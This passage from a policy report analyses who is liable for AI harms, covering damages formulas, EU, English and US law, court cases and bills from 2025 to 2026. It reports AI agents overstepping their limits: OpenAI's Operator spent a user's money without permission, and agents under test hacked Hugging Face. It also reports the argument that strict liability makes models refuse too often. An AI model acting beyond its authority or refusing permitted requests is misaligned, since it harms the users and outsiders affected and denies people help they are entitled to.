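*N* is the expected cost of the catastrophes that nobody could pay for. CP is the person's own compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. EP measures how far the precautions that would have prevented this person's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average EP over all compensable injuries. In the trial, CP/CT is 1/100 and every participant's injury has the same cause, so each gets a hundredth of $2 billion, or $20 million. A participant whose injury had only a fifth of the average connection to the catastrophe would get $4 million. The last part of the formula, EP/EA, is meant to stop developers from preventing embarrassing small incidents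 while leaving the large risk alone, a danger that Weil acknowledges in the comments on his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024).

The $2 billion is correct only if the smaller harm was certain to happen. If the chance of such a warning was only one in ten, the expected compensable harm was $1 million and the formula gives a total award of $20 billion. The less likely the warning, the larger the award has to be, until the company can't pay that either. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if developers expect few warnings before a catastrophe. Partly for that reason, he would also require them to carry insurance coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities.

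American courts would have to change the law considerably to adopt the proposal. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to let those damages greatly exceed compensation. In the trial, punitive damages are 200 times as large as compensation. Weil thinks courts have the power to make these changes, but that legislation is more likely to bring them about.

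Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the awards, even if lawful, would make developers more careful, because juries' estimates of risk would vary so much that a developer might do better to spend its money on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury has at least seen the system fail. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation, but juries' estimates would still vary.

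Trout would have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the other respondents had predicted. In theory this encourages honesty. Developers could still collude, so Trout would fine them heavily if they did. The fee is clearly better than punitive damages in one way, because developers pay it whether or not there is a warning. But the experts may know very little about the probability of an event that has never happened.

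Ramakrishnan objects to the other half of Weil's proposal, strict liability. If the clinic's tool, worth $50,000 to the two companies, also gives patients $10,000 of benefits that nobody pays for, its total value is $60,000. That exceeds its full cost of $53,000, so the clinic should use it. Strict liability, unlike negligence, would still drive the tool off the market, because it would make the companies bear the full $53,000 while receiving only $50,000 of the benefits.

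Weil would use subsidies to reward such benefits, and Ramakrishnan quotes Shavell taking the same position. A $10,000 subsidy would save the tool. But Ramakrishnan argues that developers also make many smaller decisions, such as whether a model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A strictly liable developer gains by making the model refuse too often, and a general subsidy doesn't change that. He is probably right about general-purpose models, whose uses are too varied for a government to subsidise one by one.

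Weil's case is stronger where nobody yet knows what adequate care would be. A developer can usually avoid a finding of negligence by following established safety practices, but no established practice makes very capable models reliably safe. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new practices. Like blame, though, liability of any kind can discourage developers from investigating risks. Weil's formula partly allows for this by counting risks the developer should have known about. Ramakrishnan thinks changes to liability rules can't adequately solve the problem, and wants the government or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate.

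### Insurance and no-fault compensation

Another way to cover very large losses is to divide them into layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a version of the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States. Under the Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. With the same limits, the first two layers would cover less than 1.5 per cent of the losses in Weil's trillion-dollar catastrophe.

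Weil rejects this model because it limits what the industry can lose. He thinks it makes sense only if liability exists to compensate victims, whereas he mainly wants to prevent the catastrophe. Trout identifies a related flaw in the fees that nuclear operators paid for government cover. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so operators couldn't lower them by running a plant more safely.

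Companies may also expect the government to rescue them after a disaster, even if it hasn't promised to. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout gives two conditions for this expectation to arise in advanced AI. The disaster must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the industry must seem so important to the economy or national security that the government would support it afterwards. A company that believes both conditions hold has less reason to buy insurance or make itself safer. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise not to help, so they should at least charge for the help in advance.

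Liability can also fail when losses are very small. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, and few people would sue over that amount. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), which recounts the case, suggests no-fault compensation as one possible answer to harms by AI agents. A fund would pay victims quickly, without anyone having to prove who was to blame. The clinic's patient would then no longer have to wait while the developer and the clinic accused each other.

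The drawback of a fund is that it can remove the incentive to prevent harm. If the developer and the clinic both paid a flat levy and faced no other liability, neither would save anything by taking care, and the expected cost would return to $100,000 a year. The patient would be fully compensated, but the injury would be five times as likely as it needed to be. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the further problem that, when taxpayers support the fund, the public bears the losses while companies keep the profits. The fund could charge careless companies more, or recover its payments from them afterwards, but it would then need to find out which companies had been careless.

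## How the law in force assigns liability

Judges assign liability using legal categories that are mostly older than AI, and a victim's lawyer has to fit the facts into one of them. The category determines where the court looks for what went wrong. So judges are rarely free to choose the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

### Defects, conduct and agents

The clinic's patient could bring a product liability claim against the company that makes the note-taking tool. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that US law holds commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of products with a defective design, a manufacturing fault or poor accompanying information. The patient would have to show that the tool was defective, which is close to the model view, although the defect could equally be in a filter or a warning label.

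In a negligence claim, she would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that the failure injured her. She could sue the developer that dropped the filter or the clinic that stopped its reviews. Most claims against careless deployers are for negligence, since a clinic that only uses a tool hasn't sold anyone a defective product.

Agency law covers people and companies that act through others. An employer has to pay for harm that its staff wrongfully cause at work, even if the employer was careful. *Insuring emerging risks* describes extending this rule to AI agents that act for their designers or users as plausible. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wants the law to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. He points out in *AI and Liability* (2026) that a company has one more reason to replace its human writers with AI if it is liable for their mistakes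 but not for the AI's.

### Choi's objection to product liability

Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that product liability focuses on a system's unsafe features rather than on the people who designed, tested and maintained it, which lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they cause. Under negligence, a court would ask whether those people had been careful enough. Choi also doubts that an AI system is a "product" in the usual sense, because teams of people go on managing it after its release. He worries that the label encourages companies to release a system and take no responsibility for what happens next.

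Choi's proposal needs a standard of care, and AI developers don't yet agree on one. He tentatively prefers the standard that courts apply to doctors, who are not negligent if they follow an established custom of their profession, even a minority one. Experts would have to testify about what developers do, and courts could still punish practices that nobody defends. But if every developer has dropped a safeguard, dropping it becomes the custom. The ordinary test of reasonable care avoids this problem because it lets a court find a whole industry careless.

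Supporters of product liability reply that a victim can see what a product did but not how its makers worked. The patient can prove that the tool wrote 50 when the doctor said 15, but she would struggle to prove which test an engineer skipped. According to an essay in Noema, developers are negligent only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, defends product liability on the economic ground that it gives companies a reason to find out about risks they are well placed to reduce. Choi says a similar argument for strict liability fails if developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

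Product liability and negligence are closer than they appear. Choi notes that most American product liability law now depends on reasonableness, so a court that examines a design will often end up examining the designers' choices. A court can also sometimes find negligence without examining what happened inside the company. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Lawyers usually plead both grounds where they can. Choi is right that product liability emphasizes the product, but a victim who begins there can still examine the developers' choices once the court orders the company to hand over its documents.

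### Provider and deployer in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't give an injured person a claim for damages. It assigns duties by role, and regulators enforce them with fines. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must manage risks, document the system and have it assessed for conformity with the rules before sale. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk. The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a company would break this rule if it gave the job to a clerk with no power to act.

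The roles can change hands. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system; or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties for that system, even though it may know very little about the model. The original provider would no longer have those duties.

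An amendment of July 2026 partly addresses this problem by requiring the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a developer whose customer ignored the warning, but it also gives every developer of a general-purpose system a reason to include one. The employer would then have all the duties without any right to the developer's help.

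It is not yet clear how much a company can alter a system before becoming its provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

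The same regulation created one duty divided between providers and deployers, starting on 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce intimate images of people without their consent, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such images. The regulation also addresses the consent problem that led Narayanan and Kapoor to withdraw this example. The provider of a system intended to make intimate images should distribute it in a way that collects proof of consent, so the check happens outside the model.

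### Who compensates the victim in the EU

Compensation comes under a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the product liability rules of 1985. According to the European Parliament's summary, it extends "product" to software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The original text set the start date a day later, which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected.

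Liability is strict, so the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Those requirements could include some of the AI Act's rules.

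The clinic's patient could sue the maker of the note-taking tool, and the developer of the speech model as the manufacturer of a defective component. Neither could reduce what it owes her by pointing out that the clinic had stopped its reviews. The directive does not apply to the clinic unless it has substantially modified the tool. It also does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, and only individuals can claim. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system would get nothing, and neither would the building-supply firm that lost £38,000.

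The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was meant to cover some of these cases. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary*, it applied to fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, whatever the system's level of risk. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused the output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it.

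The surviving directive covers manufacturers. A person harmed by a defective model can therefore rely on common European rules, while a person harmed by a careless deployer depends mostly on national law. The withdrawal left EU compensation law closer to the model view than the Commission had planned.

### English law starts from the contract

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics, has set out how English law would treat unintended AI harms. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026 after a public consultation, according to Freshfields (*UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement doesn't bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

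The statement begins with contracts. Whittaker (2026), who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that companies in an AI supply chain are free to divide the risk between them and limit their liability. How they divide it will depend partly on bargaining power. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons says that frontier model developers frequently disclaim liability for the accuracy of outputs, and that suppliers may pass these limits on to their customers. A small clinic at the end of such a chain could be left with a loss that none of its suppliers has agreed to share.

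The patient has no contract with the developer, so she would rely on negligence. Whittaker reports that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough. For most harms, this puts liability near the point of use, which is consistent with the deployer view.

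The statement, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, treats misuse differently from harm an AI system does autonomously. A developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company had the power to stop the misuse and didn't use it. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the case must be for either to be liable. But when an AI system acting autonomously does harm, one or both are "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. So a developer would probably not be liable if its model wrote an innocent-looking email for a phishing gang, but a company would probably be liable if its agents broke into someone else's computers.

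Schneier's proposal, at least in its simplest form, fails in English law. An employer is liable for its employees' wrongs because employees are legal persons who can commit them, and an AI system is not a legal person. This may make little practical difference in hospitals, which owe their patients a duty of safe treatment that they can't pass to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya explains that a hospital would probably be liable for harm done by an AI tool even if the hospital had not used it negligently.

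The final statement also added that if several parties breach their duties and contribute to a single harm, a court may accept that each "materially contributed", even though no breach was necessary or sufficient by itself. This principle could help in the case where the clinic and the developer each escaped the but-for test by pointing to the other's failure.

Strict product liability is narrower in England than in the EU. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that in England it covers an AI system built into a physical object, such as a smart fridge, but probably not software sold alone. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, intends to review this. Until the law changes, a patient harmed by software sold alone will probably have to prove carelessness in England, but only a defect in the EU.

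### Whom claimants have pursued

Few AI cases have reached judgment. The best-known disputes involve five groups of facts.

| Dispute | Party pursued | Its role | Main legal ground | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Air Canada | Deployer | Negligent misrepresentation | Passenger won in February 2024 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Workday | Supplier of hiring software | Discrimination law, with Workday as the employers' agent | Judge let the claim proceed in July 2024 |
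| Two publishers against Google, Munich | Google | Developer and deployer | Companies' right to protect their reputation | Interim injunction in May 2026, not final |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Character.AI and Google | Developer and deployer, and alleged supplier | Product liability and negligence | Parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and similar suits | OpenAI | Developer and deployer | Product liability and negligence | OpenAI faced a dozen suits in August 2026 |

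After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia summarised this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$800 in total. To reach this decision, it didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or why its answer was wrong. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

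Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. He sued Workday, not the employers. The judge held that Workday (the company, not its AI) could count as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the work of rejecting applicants, which their own staff would traditionally do. Agency law therefore let a claimant sue the deployers' supplier directly. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated.

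The Munich case is the most fully reasoned of the five. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is from 28 May, though many reports date it to June. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a publishing house, and the AI summary for that search described the publisher as known for dubious practices. Google's AI had confused the publisher with other companies, and one source it cited didn't mention the publisher.

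Google argued that it ran a search engine, which under German precedent has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. It added that users know they should check AI answers. The court disagreed because the summary was Google's own statement, written in its own words and containing claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could also have checked the summary against its sources. The judges noted that Google's position would leave the publisher without a remedy unless the falsehood was obvious, since it couldn't sue websites that had never made the accusation.

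The ruling orders Google to stop but awards no damages, and it required no proof of fault. Google told The Decoder that the summaries are meant to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), and it said it would appeal (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). The court reasoned in part that only Google could influence the algorithms. A shop that rents a chatbot from a developer has much less influence over the chatbot's algorithms, so the ruling may not settle what the shop owes.

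The suits over deaths rely more on claims that the product was defective. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 the judge in his mother's case let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties then agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, make similar claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI denies causing his death and says he misused the service.

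In three of the five disputes, one company had both trained the model and offered it to the public, so the courts didn't have to choose between developer and deployer. Courts have rarely decided cases like the clinic's, in which separate companies blame each other.

### What AB 316 takes away

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies on this law in its suit over the Hugging Face break-in.

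The defence that an AI system acted autonomously was not strong even before AB 316. Choi wrote in 2024 that a developer who released a volatile system without proper controls would probably be responsible if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. AB 316 makes that responsibility more certain, and claimants no longer have to argue about whether a machine can act for itself.

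AB 316 stops companies from pleading a responsibility gap, but it doesn't make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. Defendants can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their conduct didn't cause it or that someone else was partly at fault. The clinic and the developer may therefore go on blaming each other, although neither can blame the model. If a careful company's system does something nobody could have expected, the victim may well lose.

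### Whether any of this reaches incentives

The social media verdicts of March 2026 are the best test so far of the market view in court. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman said that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health when she was a child. Her lawyers attacked features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, which hold users' attention and so bring in advertising revenue. The jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta was to pay 70 per cent of the total. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law.

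The Los Angeles result supports Choi in one respect. The judge had ruled out strict product liability, so the jury considered what the companies' staff knew and did, and Meta's chief executive had to testify. Focusing on design also helped the claimant avoid Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Choi notes that a growing number of courts allow such claims about addictive features. AI companies may have even less protection, because their own systems produce the output.

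The law can hold a company liable for a product feature that exists because it makes money. Whether that changes the company's incentive to keep the feature depends on how much it has to pay. Meta's share of the Los Angeles award, $4.2 million, equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue, and the New Mexico penalty equals about 16 hours. But the Los Angeles case was a test for thousands of similar claims. If 2,000 claimants each won as much from Meta, it would owe $8.4 billion. TikTok and Snap settled with the plaintiff in that case before the trial, so the companies that went to trial weren't the only ones to pay.

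Neither case sought to hold competition itself liable, and courts have no obvious way to do so, but competition can serve as evidence. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI compressed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch a day before a Google event. If a jury believes this, the rush to beat Google will help to show that OpenAI was careless, but it won't make Google liable for choosing the date. If the hurried release had injured nobody, there would have been no negligence claim, since, as Choi explains, negligence requires an injury as well as risky conduct.

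## How legislators have drafted new rules since 2025

Legislators, unlike courts, can act before anyone is injured and create their own legal categories. Most of their drafts since 2025 specify who is responsible for harm and under what condition. Changing a few words in either part can shift the cost from one company to another.

### Two Senate bills with opposite defaults

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable if it "failed to exercise reasonable care" in designing a system or warning about its risks, or if the system did not match an express promise. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

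The Act's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". This writes the model view into law, because a tendency that training produced by accident would count as part of the developer's design.

The Act treats deployers much more leniently. They are liable only if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, and the clinic that stopped its nurse's reviews did neither. If the patient sued the developer and the clinic under the Act, the court would have to dismiss the clinic on request, as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. She could still sue the clinic for negligence under state law, which the Act overrides only where the two conflict. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the clinic would owe whatever the developer would have owed. Deployers would therefore have good reason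 to check a supplier's finances, but less reason to check how their own staff use the tool.

The Act is unclear on two points. When both companies contributed to a harm, each is "jointly and severally liable", which normally means that either may have to pay for all of it. But the same sentence limits this to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which means nearly the opposite. The Act also imposes liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general but no companies, so the building-supply firm that lost £38,000 would probably have no claim.

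Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, had proposed nearly the reverse three months earlier. Under the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be "immune from civil liability for errors generated by an artificial intelligence product" when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In exchange, the developer must publish a model card, a document describing the system's training data, test results and limitations. It must also publish the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour, withholding only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. A reckless developer gets no immunity. Haykel calls this type of offer a "carrot" and liability a "stick".

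In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity". She is right, since it would not protect the firm whose system misread the tenant's message about gas, because nobody sorting repair requests for a housing association is a licensed professional advising a client. In the clinic's case, however, the doctor alone would usually have to answer for the wrong dose.

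De Chiara and colleagues found that this arrangement works badly when customers can't see how reliable a system is, because a developer then earns nothing by improving it. Lummis's disclosures are a sensible response to that problem. But a model card only has to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so an industry that published vague cards would still qualify. A card for a general product also may not include what a doctor needs to know, such as how often the tool mishears drug names in her patients' accents.

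Neither bill has advanced past introduction. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists Durbin and Hawley's bill only as introduced. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors for Lummis's bill and no action since its introduction. Her bill was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025, a year ago.

### Agents that attack strangers

Both of those bills were written with a customer in mind. The AI LEAD Act's rules on defects concern a product "at the time of sale or distribution", but OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Two proposals from October 2026 deal more directly with agents that harm outsiders.

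Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and set separate liability tests for an agent's operator and its developer. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could both prosecute. The fullest account of the bill is a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

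The test for developers is much easier for a prosecutor to meet, because "should have known" is the language of negligence. A prosecutor would not have to prove that OpenAI's staff expected an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability, so it plainly knew they could hack, and the trial would be about whether its isolation and monitoring were reasonable. In its current lawsuit, LASST has the harder task of proving knowledge. The easier test also means that people could face criminal charges for carelessness, and Murphy wants executives to risk prison. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley described a more symmetrical rule when he previewed the bill, with AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

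Reports from that week differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they planned to, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they already had.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a draft of her CLAIM Act a few days later. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The bill seems meant to help victims like Hugging Face, which had bought nothing from OpenAI. An earlier draft, a 269-page proposal that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte,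 was more accommodating to the industry and would have frozen state rules on AI development. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported in June that progressives in her own state were objecting to it.

### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would protect users rather than third parties. It would classify chatbots as consumer products and require providers to make sure that using one "does not cause injury to a user". Giella (2026) explains in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that a provider could be liable even if it took all reasonable care. "Provider" includes businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available, so the bill would cover a shop that rents one for its website. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court would normally dismiss that shop from a lawsuit.

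The duty also looks broader than strict liability usually is. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer's care becomes irrelevant only once a claimant proves a defect. The quoted words from A5607 mention only an injury. Suppose a chatbot accurately lists a medicine's side effects, and a frightened user stops taking it and falls ill. On a literal reading, the provider would be liable, and its safest response would be to make the chatbot refuse to discuss medicines. Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to have this effect on general-purpose models, and A5607 covers general-purpose chatbots. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would excuse companies that made reasonable efforts.

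A5607 has moved further than the federal drafts. A committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one with one abstention, and in mid-November it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

| Proposal | Who would answer for harm | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; sometimes deployer | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Introduced September 2025 |
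| RISE Act | The professional, if the developer discloses | Existing professional duties | Introduced June 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operator and developer of a hacking agent | Knowledge for the operator, inadequate safeguards for the developer | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developer | Harm, even with reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot provider, including distributors | Injury to a user, even with reasonable care | In committee, November 2026 |

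### Colorado's argument over sharing the duties

Colorado has drafted more versions of the rules dividing responsibility between developers and deployers than any other jurisdiction. Its AI Act of May 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, but the developer's duty covered only risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses". Deployers also had to run risk-management programmes, assess each system's impact and let people appeal decisions. The law was due to take effect in February 2026.

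Most of the ongoing work therefore fell on employers, hospitals and schools, which had not built the systems and often couldn't examine them. In a special session in August 2025, the law's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, proposed a replacement that made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for violations. Technology companies refused to accept liability for their customers' actions. The talks collapsed over that wording, and the legislature only delayed the law to 30 June 2026.

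The law never took effect in that form. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened, arguing that the law forced companies to adjust their results by demographic group. A court suspended enforcement. In May the legislature replaced the Act with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027 and drops the general duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. Developers will have to document a system's intended uses and limitations for their customers. Deployers will have to tell people when they are using such a system, explain unfavorable decisions and offer human review. Existing law still governs liability for discrimination, and each company is liable according to its own fault.

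Dividing liability by fault gives each company more reason to take care than the equal split that failed in the clinic's figures. It differs from Rodriguez's version when one company can't pay. If a bankrupt start-up was mostly at fault for a biased hiring tool, joint and several liability would let the rejected applicant recover everything from the employer, but under a division by fault the applicant bears the shortfall. Developers and deployers each got rid of the burden they most disliked, and the people the systems assess are no longer owed a duty of care.

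### Model, use or company

Colorado's law applies to particular uses of a model, so it covers a model when it ranks job applicants but not when it suggests recipes. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million, regardless of their use. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

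Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the Trump White House, reject both triggers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A computing threshold goes out of date quickly because developers keep finding ways to make models more capable with the same amount of training, for instance by letting them reason for longer before answering. A threshold based on use creates paperwork for thousands of ordinary businesses and misses dangers that arise before a model has any customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research. Regulators could then examine the company's security, its testing and how it uses models internally, much as bank regulators supervise a bank rather than each loan.

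The events of July 2026 support them fairly well. A law about hiring or lending would not have covered a test of an unreleased model, and the failures were largely organisational. The obvious gap is that a spending threshold will miss a small company with a dangerous model, and there will be more such companies as models of a given ability become cheaper to build.

The laws states have enacted combine the triggers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to identify a "frontier developer". Its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

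New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction during its passage. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* described the pending bill as covering models built with vast computing or financial resources. That version would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from 1 January 2027 developers with over $500 million in revenue will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

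Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Unlike the other two laws, it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits cover a company's conduct, this is the closest any state has come to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

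California's rule applies only when both the model and the company are large. This exempts university laboratories and start-ups, but also any other developer that meets only one condition. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government pause or shut down dangerous systems, would apply to AI firms with $500 million in revenue or to models that used $100 million of computing power, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*. It would therefore cover a small but well-funded developer whose model reached the computing threshold.

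SB 53 and the RAISE Act give an injured person no new right to damages. Officials enforce them, and a company can comply in full and still cause harm. The two laws complement the liability bills, which apply only after someone has been hurt.

### The White House prefers existing law

The Trump administration opposes most new rules and says that the threat of lawsuits will ensure safety instead. Stanciuc reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Six months earlier, the White House had recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully, according to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026).

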